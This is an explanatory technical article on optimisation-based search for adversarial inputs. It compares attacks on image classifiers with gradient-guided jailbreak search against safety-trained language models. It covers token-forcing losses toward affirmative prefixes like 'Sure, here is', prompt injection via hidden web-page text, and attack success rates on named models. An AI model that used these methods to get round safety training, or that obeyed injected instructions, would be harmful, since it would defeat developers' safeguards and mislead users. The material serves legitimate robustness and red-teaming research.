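# Optimisation-based search for inputs that trigger unsafe model behaviour, compared with adversarial examples for classifiers

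## What it means to search for an input

Input search uses an optimiser to find an input that makes a trained machine-learning model do something the searcher chose in advance. The model stays fixed and only the input changes, such as the pixels of a photograph or some of the words in a prompt. Researchers first studied the problem on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. There the aim is a wrong label, and the altered input that produces it, usually only slightly different from the original, is called an adversarial example. Since 2023 much of the work has moved to large language models, where the aim can be a whole course of behaviour, such as answering a request that the developer trained the model to refuse. Both problems use the same formula, but almost everything the searcher has to put into it is different.

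### A model with fixed weights

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers $x$ into an output $f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the internal numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the function does. To train the network, the developer runs it on many examples, measures its error with a loss function, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss. The developer chooses these adjustments using the gradient, a list of derivatives that gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Lecture notes from MIT contrast training with an attack, which keeps $\theta$ fixed and optimises over the input. When the input is an image, the attacker's gradient therefore has one entry per pixel instead of one per weight.

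A toy spam filter counts the words in an email, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $s = w \cdot x$. It blocks any email that scores above zero. The word "prize" has weight +2 and the word "agenda" has weight −1.5, so an email with one "prize" scores 2 and is blocked. To retrain the filter, a developer uses the gradient of $s$ with respect to the weights, which is the word counts $x$, whereas a spammer rewriting the email uses the gradient with respect to the input, which is $w$. Adding "agenda" twice brings the score to 2 − 3 = −1, and the email gets through. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes similar early attacks on spam filters, in which the attacker changed the words with the largest absolute weights first, so as to change few words and keep the message readable. In a deep network the input gradient differs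 from point to point, so the searcher has to recompute it after each step, using the same backward calculation as training.

### One label, or one token after another

A classifier outputs a single label from a fixed set. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write it as $f:\mathbb{R}^m \to \{1,\dots,k\}$, a map from $m$ pixel values to one of $k$ labels. The classifier normally computes a confidence value for each class and outputs the class with the highest value. In their best-known demonstration, they altered correctly labelled photographs, by amounts hard to see, until an image network labelled every one of them "ostrich". A search for such an alteration has to raise the confidence value for "ostrich" and check whether it is the highest.

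Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, define such a model as a map from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next one. To produce a response, the software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again (the field's word for this is autoregressive generation). The probability of a response of $H$ tokens, given a prompt of $n$ tokens, is then a product:

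$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1}).$$

If "Good" has probability 0.5 as the first token, and "morning" has probability 0.8 after it, the response opens with "Good morning" 40% of the time.

The prompt fixes a distribution over strings, and each response is a sample from it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens, and a great many of them may amount to the same behaviour. For example, a chatbot can write a limerick about a kettle in more ways than anyone could list. An extended behaviour, meaning an outcome defined over a whole response or a series of actions, therefore corresponds to a huge set of strings with no sharp boundary, and the model does not output a number for the set as a whole. Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness, and *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*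 (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) used this method in its experiments. The problem is still not smooth, because a small change to the prompt can change an early token and, with it, everything that follows.

### Safety training and refusal

A language model is first trained to predict internet text. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, developers then usually fine-tune it on a smaller set of good answers, collect human comparisons between answers, train a reward model on those comparisons, and use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce text with a high reward. The model learns to refuse during these later stages. In terms of the product formula, they make an apology likely and a compliant answer unlikely after a request the developer wants declined. A compliant answer is still possible, however, and the model may still have the underlying ability. NIST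 warns that attackers can target these interventions to recover what the training suppressed. A search against a safety-trained model looks for a prompt that makes the compliant answer likely again.

Refusal now works well on plain requests. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests, with few needless refusals of benign ones. These rates reveal little about how the model would respond to inputs found by a determined search. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreaking with its own experiments, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models that strongly refuse direct requests are not necessarily robust to adversarial ones.

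*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compares search with one-shot persuasion on three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study covered 7,826 harmful aims and counted an attempt as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Among prompts that each model answered, an adaptive tree search, which follows up the more promising variants of a prompt, had attack success rates (the share of attempts counted as successful) of 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%. One-shot persuasion, which involves no search, had rates of 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. Fable 5 was by far the hardest of the three to persuade in one shot, but only slightly harder to attack by search. Besides training, Anthropic's account of the safeguards around Fable 5 lists classifiers, access controls and offline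 monitoring.

### The general problem

Both kinds of search fit one line:

$$x^\star \in \arg\max_{x\in\Phi} S(f(x)).$$

The goal is to find an input in $\Phi$ that maximises the score $S$ of the model's output. Biggio and Roli give a broader version in which the objective also depends on what the attacker knows, and they also use it for attacks on training data. To turn the formula into an input-search experiment, researchers have to make four choices.

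The score is a number computed from the model's output that the search can increase. For a classifier, the obvious choice is its confidence in the wrong label. For a language model, the searcher needs a proxy for unsafe behaviour, often the probability that the response begins with a particular phrase.

The admissible set $\Phi$ contains the inputs the searcher may use. For photographs, it usually contains only images very close to the original. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the typical example of changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. A malicious program must still run after the attacker has disguised it, so Biggio and Roli describe attacks that may increase certain instruction counts but never decrease them. In a chat, the user controls the text of a message but not the developer's system prompt or the markers that separate turns. Carlini and colleagues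 point out that an attacker who could write the last tokens before the response would have a much easier job.

The next part is the search procedure, the method for moving through $\Phi$. It may follow gradients across pixels, swap tokens, or try rewritten prompts and keep the good ones. The last part is the test of success, which determines whether the chosen outcome occurred. Carlini and colleagues wrote theirs as a yes-or-no function applied to the generated text. For a model that samples its responses, they suggested testing instead whether the probability of a "yes" exceeds some threshold $\varepsilon$. The test they actually used was a crude check for words from a list.

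The score a search optimises and the test of whether it succeeded are easy to confuse, because for a classifier they nearly coincide. Once a classifier's confidence in the wrong label exceeds its confidence in every other label, it outputs the wrong label. For a language model, a high score doesn't guarantee success. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse to write limericks. A search might make the chatbot almost certain to begin with "Here is a limerick", but the response could still turn into an apology or prose on the second line. A person or another model has to read the response to judge whether the search succeeded.

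| | Image classifier | Safety-trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome sought | One wrong label | An extended behaviour |
| Input | Pixels, treated as continuous values | Tokens from a finite vocabulary |
| Usual admissible set | Images close to the original | Any text the searcher can place in the prompt |
| Score | Confidence in the wrong label | A stand-in, such as the probability of an opening phrase |
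| Test of success | Compare two labels | Judge a whole response or series of actions |

Turning a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog changes the label but is not an attack, so researchers restrict the admissible set to pictures that are still recognisably of the cat. Rando and colleagues explain that this restriction has no natural counterpart for jailbreaks, since the developer wants certain outputs never to appear, whatever the input. They think this leaves the language-model problem less well defined and harder to measure. They also report the opposite view, that "never produce this" is a simpler goal than "label everything correctly", and reply that the same knowledge can come out in many forms, including as answers to a series of innocent-looking subquestions. Their reply seems right for dangerous information, but it has less force where the forbidden outcome is a single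 checkable action, such as sending a particular email.

### What the searcher can see

The searcher's access to the model determines which procedures are possible. A searcher with white-box access has the weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. How much black-box access reveals depends on the interface. NIST notes that some services return token probabilities with the text or let users adjust the sampling, while others do neither. Gray-box access covers the cases in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

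Black-box searchers usually know something about the target model. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and that its developer trained it on pictures of animals. That can be enough for the searcher to build or borrow a surrogate model they can fully access, run the search on it, and try the result on the target.

White-box tests are meant to approximate the worst case, in which an attacker has full access to the model and full knowledge of its defences. Few outsiders see the weights of a commercial model, but a developer who tests under these conditions does not have to guess how much a future attacker will find out.

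### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The person typing is the attacker. In a prompt injection the user is honest and the attacker is a third party, who places text in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. A harmless version would be a recipe site with a concealed line that makes every AI summary of the page end by praising teapots. NIST traces the weakness to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes text that somebody typed into a form. (NIST also uses "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user, which blurs the terms.)

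The distinction between jailbreaks and injections mostly changes $\Phi$ and the test. Carlini and colleagues note that a jailbreak doesn't need to be stealthy, whereas an injection may face tighter constraints. The categories can overlap. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy; one that merely redirects a permitted task does not qualify. Their experiments show that when a model acts as an agent, using tools and storing memories, the test has to cover more than the final message, because a filter can catch an unsafe reply after the plan, the memory or the tool calls have already gone wrong.

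In an early survey, *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, Mozes, He and colleagues (2023) classify both attacks as vulnerabilities left by imperfect prevention. These vulnerabilities allow the original threats, such as phishing emails and malware, to return.

### Who searches, and why

Attackers are the most obvious people to search for such inputs, though they may not use an optimiser. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. The study covers only one product and one kind of fraud, but it gives some reason to doubt that criminals use the methods described in research papers.

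Evaluators search for inputs to find out how badly a system can behave. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose worst-case behaviour is worth studying even if nobody would deliberately cause a crash. One successful search proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search may only mean that the search was too weak to find one.

A search can fail even when the input it is looking for exists. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector for malicious PDF files, and only 0.025% of samples evaded a nonlinear version of it under their most aggressive attack. They suspected that nonlinear classifiers were inherently robust. A gradient-based attack published soon afterwards defeated that kind of classifier, and the same two researchers later used it against PDF detectors. A decade later, Carlini and colleagues found that existing search methods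 for text missed adversarial prompts even in cases built to guarantee that one existed.

Developers can also train on the inputs they find. Szegedy and colleagues tried this in their first paper on the subject. They mixed a continually refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small network for reading handwritten digits. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size with a standard penalty on large weights and about 1.3% with dropout, another common technique. They measured ordinary accuracy, so the experiment did not show that the retrained network was hard to attack.

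### A short chronology

Two groups arrived at the gradient method independently in 2013. Biggio's group worked on security and wanted to evade detectors. Szegedy's group wanted to understand what image networks had learned. Biggio and Roli report that Szegedy's group expected the label to change only if the object or its background visibly changed.

- **2004:** Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, show that a few well-chosen word changes get spam past linear filters.
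- **2013:** Biggio's group uses gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers, and Szegedy and colleagues do so for deep image networks, coining the term "adversarial examples".
- **2014:** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, present a much faster way to find such inputs and use it in training.
- **June 2023:** Carlini and colleagues turn the question on safety-trained language models. Existing text searches mostly fail, but altered images work on models that accept them.
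- **July 2023:** Zou and colleagues publish Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided search for strings of tokens to add to a prompt, and some of the strings also work on commercial chatbots.
- **2026:** Mia and colleagues catalogue 116 distinct jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, including attacks on the memory and tools of AI agents.

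## How adversarial examples are found for classifiers

A searcher who attacks an image classifier can write down the whole problem before starting. Suppose the input $x$ is a photograph of a cat from a test set. Somebody has already labelled it, so the correct answer $y$ is "cat". The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, $L(x,y)=-\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. With ten possible labels, any loss above 2.30 guarantees a mistake, because the other nine labels then share more than 0.9 of the probability and at least one of them must beat "cat". The loss is also differentiable, so the searcher can compute how each pixel affects it. The last ingredient is a limit $\varepsilon$ on the change $\delta$:

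$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y).$$

With an objective this clear, Rando and colleagues note, automated attacks on classifiers outperformed people and consistently found worst-case inputs.

### The limit on the change

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets the searcher change every value by up to eight levels, which is hard to see. This limit applies to $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the largest change to any single value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes two other common measures. $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, and $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between two images, which can stay small even when many pixels change slightly.

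Limiting how much each pixel can change keeps an image's original label correct, so nobody has to check thousands of altered images by eye. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the limit as a rough proxy for how similar two images look to a person. They also criticise an earlier paper for setting it far too high. That paper reported 70% accuracy with $\varepsilon = 0.7$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. But an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey, so a competent attack would have fooled any classifier.

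Many changes to an image exceed the perturbation limit without changing its correct label. Rotating a photograph of a cat by a few degrees can change some pixel values by far more than 8/255, though it still shows the same cat. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that state-of-the-art models are also vulnerable to rotations and shifts. The security company McAfee got a Tesla's driver-assistance system to go 50 mph over the speed limit by sticking a two-inch strip of black tape on a sign. Rando and colleagues therefore describe robustness within the perturbation limit as necessary but not sufficient for real robustness.

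### How small changes add up

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. A linear classifier for these images could work like the toy spam filter, with a weight of size 0.01 (some positive, some negative) for each number, and output "cat" if the total is above zero. The attacker may move each number by $\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.031$.

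A careful attacker lowers the numbers that have positive weights and raises the ones that have negative weights. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

$$3072\times 0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.96.$$

If the attacker instead picks each direction by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel. The typical shift (one standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of values:

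$$\sqrt{3072}\times 0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.017.$$

An attacker who matches each pixel's change to the sign of its weight can easily flip the classification of an image that scores 0.5, while random noise of the same size would have to produce a shift nearly 29 standard deviations from the mean. Goodfellow and colleagues write the aligned shift in the score as $\varepsilon m n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the change to each pixel, $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights and $n$ is the number of pixels. With $\varepsilon$ and $m$ fixed, quadrupling the number of pixels quadruples the aligned shift but only doubles the typical shift from random noise.

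In one experiment, training on random noise gave little or no protection against adversarial examples. A network for reading handwritten digits, with no special training, misclassified 89.4% of them. Training it on two kinds of random noise left the error rate at 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%, though this was measured only against a one-step attack.

### One step, then many

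A deep network isn't linear, but its gradient gives the best linear approximation near a particular image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies the careful attacker's recipe to that approximation:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The searcher computes the input gradient and moves every colour value by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this single step gave one network an error rate of 87.15%, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

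The trouble with one big step is that the gradient may have changed by the end of it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k},y)\big)\Big).$$

The search begins at a random point within the limit. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves any value that is too far from its original back to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a colour value starts at 100 and may move by eight levels, the projection turns 109 into 108. It also keeps every value between 0 and 255, so that the result is still an image. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

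A gradient search finds a nearby local maximum of the loss, so it might miss a much higher one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it found were far apart but had nearly equal loss. The researchers conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledge that their experiments, which covered only digits and CIFAR-10 images, can't rule out an isolated higher maximum.

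### Aiming for a particular wrong label

So far any wrong label will do, which makes the attack untargeted. In a targeted attack the searcher picks the wrong label $t$ in advance and lowers the loss for $t$ instead of raising the loss for $y$. The one-step version becomes

$$x' = x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big).$$

Making a classifier give a chosen wrong label is much harder than making it give any wrong label. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner could always get some wrong label by changing the image in a single step, but they got a randomly chosen label only 2% of the time. Repeated small steps raised the success rate for chosen labels to 99%.

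The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks depends on what the tester wants to show. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman hardly counts as a failure. Someone defending a classifier should use untargeted attacks, to show that an attacker can't make it give any wrong label.

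Carlini and Wagner also turned the search around. Instead of seeking the highest loss within a fixed limit, their best-known attack looks for the smallest change that produces the target label. It uses the network's logits $Z$, the raw class scores that the last layer converts into probabilities:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big).$$

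The function $f$ is a margin between logits. If "cat" has a logit of 6, "dog" has 4 and the target is "dog", then $f = 2$. The search raises the "dog" logit and lowers the "cat" logit until they are equal and $f$ reaches zero. With $\kappa = 0$, the search then only shrinks the change to the input. With $\kappa = 3$, it continues to widen the margin until "dog" leads by 3, so the classifier makes the mistake with more confidence.

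The constant $c$ weights the margin against the size of the change, and a binary search finds a small value of $c$ for which the attack still succeeds. To keep pixels valid, the attack optimises a free variable $w_i$ for each one and sets the pixel to $\tfrac12(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. It then rounds each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. If rounding makes the attack fail, a short search that changes one pixel value at a time repairs it.

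The choice of score strongly affected the attack's success rate. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives, including one that computed the same margin from probabilities instead of logits. For the hardest targets on handwritten digits, the probability version succeeded 18% of the time and the logit version 100%. They argued that probability-based objectives had trouble because the target's probability is close to zero and almost flat near the original image and climbs steeply later, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole search.

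### Defences that hid the gradient

All of these searches rely on a gradient that indicates how to change the input to cause a misclassification. Several defences removed this gradient but not the adversarial examples, an effect researchers call gradient masking.

Defensive distillation, a defence against adversarial examples, trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities of a first. It divides the logits by a large constant, such as 100, during training but not in use. This cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that training had made the second network's logits roughly 100 times larger to offset the division. Without the division, the probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero. Their own attack, which uses the logits directly, succeeded on every image they tried.

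Two years later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had tested all nine against attackers with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those completely and one partly.

Some defences that obstruct gradients have simple workarounds. If a defence compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, the compression step has no usable derivative. The attacker still compresses the image when running the classifier, but computes the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. Because a compressed image looks much like the original, this gradient is accurate enough to guide the search. If a defence alters images at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Combining the two methods reduced accuracy to 0% against the best of one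 group's image-transformation defences, which had previously kept it above 60%.

Masking often shows up in a defence's own test results. An attack that takes several small steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single large step, and an attacker who sees the weights should succeed more often than one who doesn't. If either result is reversed, the search is probably stuck. Removing the limit on how much the attacker can change the picture should also bring accuracy to zero, since the attacker could then replace it altogether.

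Athalye and colleagues therefore asked for adaptive attacks. The attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works, and is restricted only by the agreed threat model (the stated limits on what the attacker knows and can change). A defence that withstands earlier attacks may only have blocked the particular method they used.

### Objectives that measured the wrong thing

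By 2020 almost every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, using only techniques that other researchers had already published.

Some defences failed in familiar ways. One, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers intended this to make the gradient useless to an attacker, and the loss changes abruptly even when a pixel changes by less than 0.1%. They reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed the loss by averaging gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives far higher accuracy, so adding k-winners-take-all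 had made the network less robust.

Other evaluations had a usable gradient but used it to optimise the wrong objective. One defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to each image and checking whether the logits changed suspiciously. PGD maximises the loss, so it produces mistakes with abnormally high confidence, and pushing the loss higher made its images easier to detect. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops at the boundary between two labels, where a little noise changes the answer, so the defence detected its images too.

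Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal. They took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an altered image whose logits matched it:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|Z(x')-Z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

The detector's designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. A standard version of the detector caught 17% of attacks that used the new objective, and it caught none once the search also averaged over the noise.

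Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a search needs a consistent objective, one where a higher score always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent objective, even a perfect optimiser may reach the highest possible score and still fail, in which case more computing power does not help. They also found that no single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks.

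### Training against the search

Of the nine ICLR defences, the two that held up to their stated claims both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues give it a compact form:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current network, keeps the original labels, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered images. The developer then runs PGD again on the next batch, using the updated weights.

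Danskin's theorem implies that this works for smooth functions if the inner search finds a true maximum. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the maximum, but in practice the loss fell steadily. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 45.8% accuracy against PGD (at a limit of 8/255) scored 87.3% on unaltered images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with normal training.

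Training sometimes failed on small networks, which then assigned every image to the same class. At larger perturbation limits, networks trained only on FGSM examples learned to recognise those examples but had no resistance to PGD, a stronger search.

Most published progress since then appears on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model on each benchmark.

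| Benchmark and limit | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

These were still the best results on RobustBench in July 2026, although the newest model on it dates from 2024. They are upper limits, since a stronger attack could only lower them. The top three models all use MeanSparse, a method that thins out a network's internal features after training. AutoAttack was not designed for that step, so an adaptive attack might well lower the results.

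Perfect scores may also be out of reach because some of the permitted changes fool people too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* describes earlier work in which CIFAR-10 robustness improved with larger networks and more data but levelled off near 90%, partly for this reason. In those images, the changes stayed within the limit but made the original label wrong. This explains at most a small part of the remaining gap, and Rando and colleagues still consider even this bounded problem largely unsolved.

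### Why such inputs exist

Early explanations attributed adversarial examples to extreme non-linearity, which was thought to leave deep networks with many small pockets of inputs they got wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear classifier in the worked example. Part of their evidence was that their linear attack works, even though it takes little compute. When they moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. They also tested a strongly non-linear model that responds only to inputs near a learned centre. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was just 1.2%. Linearity could also explain why some adversarial examples fool several networks, if those networks have learned similar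 weights.

Carlini and Wagner found some support for the idea that classifiers behave almost linearly. As they moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, the logit of the target class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation with a more exact measurement. Many networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces joined at kinks, and the paper locates the kinks along a line between two inputs. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, with more kinks between them than along a random direction. This refutes the strict claim that the network is a single linear function over the whole step. A looser version could still hold, because a path can bend many times and still climb steadily, as it did for Carlini and Wagner.

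The other main explanation concerns the data. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. To test this, they altered training images until a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, relabelled the images with those labels, and trained a new network on them. Nearly all of the new labels looked wrong to a person. Yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the alterations must have contained real information about the chosen classes.

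If that is right, a network that learns to ignore fragile patterns should lose some accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found such a drop on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where robust models scored on average 7.6 percentage points below ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. This is weaker evidence than the relabelling experiment, because a robust classifier also has to learn a more complicated boundary between classes, and that alone could lower accuracy. The two explanations are compatible, since linearity accounts for how thousands of tiny changes add up, and non-robust features account for why ordinary training would give weight to such faint patterns.

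## Searching over text with gradients

The attacks on image classifiers all rely on changing an input slightly, and text does not allow slight changes. A searcher can swap "kettle" for "teapot" but can't move it 3% of the way there. The difficulty is easiest to see when the goal is as definite as a wrong label, so suppose the searcher picks one exact string and looks for a prompt that makes a language model output it. For a jailbreak the string is usually an affirmative prefix, a compliant opening phrase such as "Sure, here is". (The model may still refuse after saying it, which is a separate weakness.)

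### The loss for one fixed string

Call the target string $t$, with $T$ tokens, and the whole prompt $x$. The searcher normally controls only a suffix, a string of tokens added to the prompt. The token-forcing loss is the negative log-probability that the model outputs the target:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p(t_{1:T}\mid x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i\mid x,\,t_{1:i-1}).$$

This is the classifier's cross-entropy loss summed over several tokens, and the searcher lowers it, as in a targeted attack on an image. In the earlier example, where "Good morning" had a probability of 40%, the two tokens contribute 0.69 and 0.22 to a loss of about 0.92. Because the searcher already knows the target, a single forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) gives the probability of every token in it, without generating any text.

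A low enough loss guarantees that a model which always picks the most likely token will output the target string. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, point out that if the whole string has a probability above 0.5, every token in it must be the model's first choice. In their experiments, the model often output the string at much lower probabilities. For one fixed string, the loss therefore tracks success closely, as it does for a classifier, but the search remains hard.

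### Nothing between two tokens

A language model receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The model multiplies this vector by a table of learned weights, which picks out the token's embedding, a shorter list of numbers that the rest of the network works on. All of this is differentiable, so the searcher can compute a gradient for every entry of every one-hot vector.

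Following that gradient is harder with text than with images. A small step like those used on pixels might turn the vector for "kettle" into a mixture of 0.97 "kettle" and 0.03 "teapot". The model can process this mixture and return a loss for it, but no text corresponds to it. Rounding to the nearest real token gives "kettle" again, which undoes the step. Rounding changes an image far less, because the nearest valid colour is never more than half a level away.

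Trying every possible suffix is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. Changing one token at a time still leaves 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps at each step. Measuring each swap exactly takes a forward pass, so 500 steps would take 320 million passes.

### From single letters to whole suffixes

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to rank swaps instead of following it. They attacked a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. Replacing letter $a$ with letter $b$ changes the one-hot vector by −1 in one entry and +1 in another, so the estimated change in the loss $L$ is a difference between two entries of the gradient:

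$$\Delta_{a\to b}\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}.$$

One forward pass and one backward pass (the calculation that produces the gradient) give this estimate for every letter at every position. To combine several swaps, the attack used beam search, which keeps a few promising texts at each stage instead of one. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even counting only mistakes made with a confidence of 0.9. At a confidence of 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters.

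These were adversarial examples in the usual sense because the story had to keep its meaning. Readers cope well with altered letters, and the median accuracy of human judges fell by less than two percentage points. Swapping whole words was much harder, since replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues set rules to prevent such changes and found only 41 successful examples with one or two swapped words, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

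Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a short sequence that would work when put in front of any text, leaving the text itself unchanged. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples and used the resulting linear estimate of the loss to shortlist words for each position. A beam search then compared the shortlisted words by their actual loss. Adding three unrelated words to the start of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The method also worked on GPT-2, an early language model, where the goal was a type of content instead of a label. They also tried projected gradient descent, but ranking word swaps by the linear estimate converged faster.

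The next step came from research into what language models had already learned, rather than from work on attacks. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searched for words that would turn a task into a fill-in-the-blank question. The search takes one position at a time, shortlists the tokens with the best estimates, runs each through the model and keeps the one that actually gives the highest probability. The prompts it found read like nonsense, but with one of them the model RoBERTa judged the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt.

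Jones and colleagues returned to finding failures. Their method, ARCA, searches over the prompt and the output together. For example, it can look for French words that GPT-2 continues in English. They suspected that an estimate made at the current token is not very informative about distant tokens, so they averaged the estimates made at several random tokens. ARCA still updates one position at a time.

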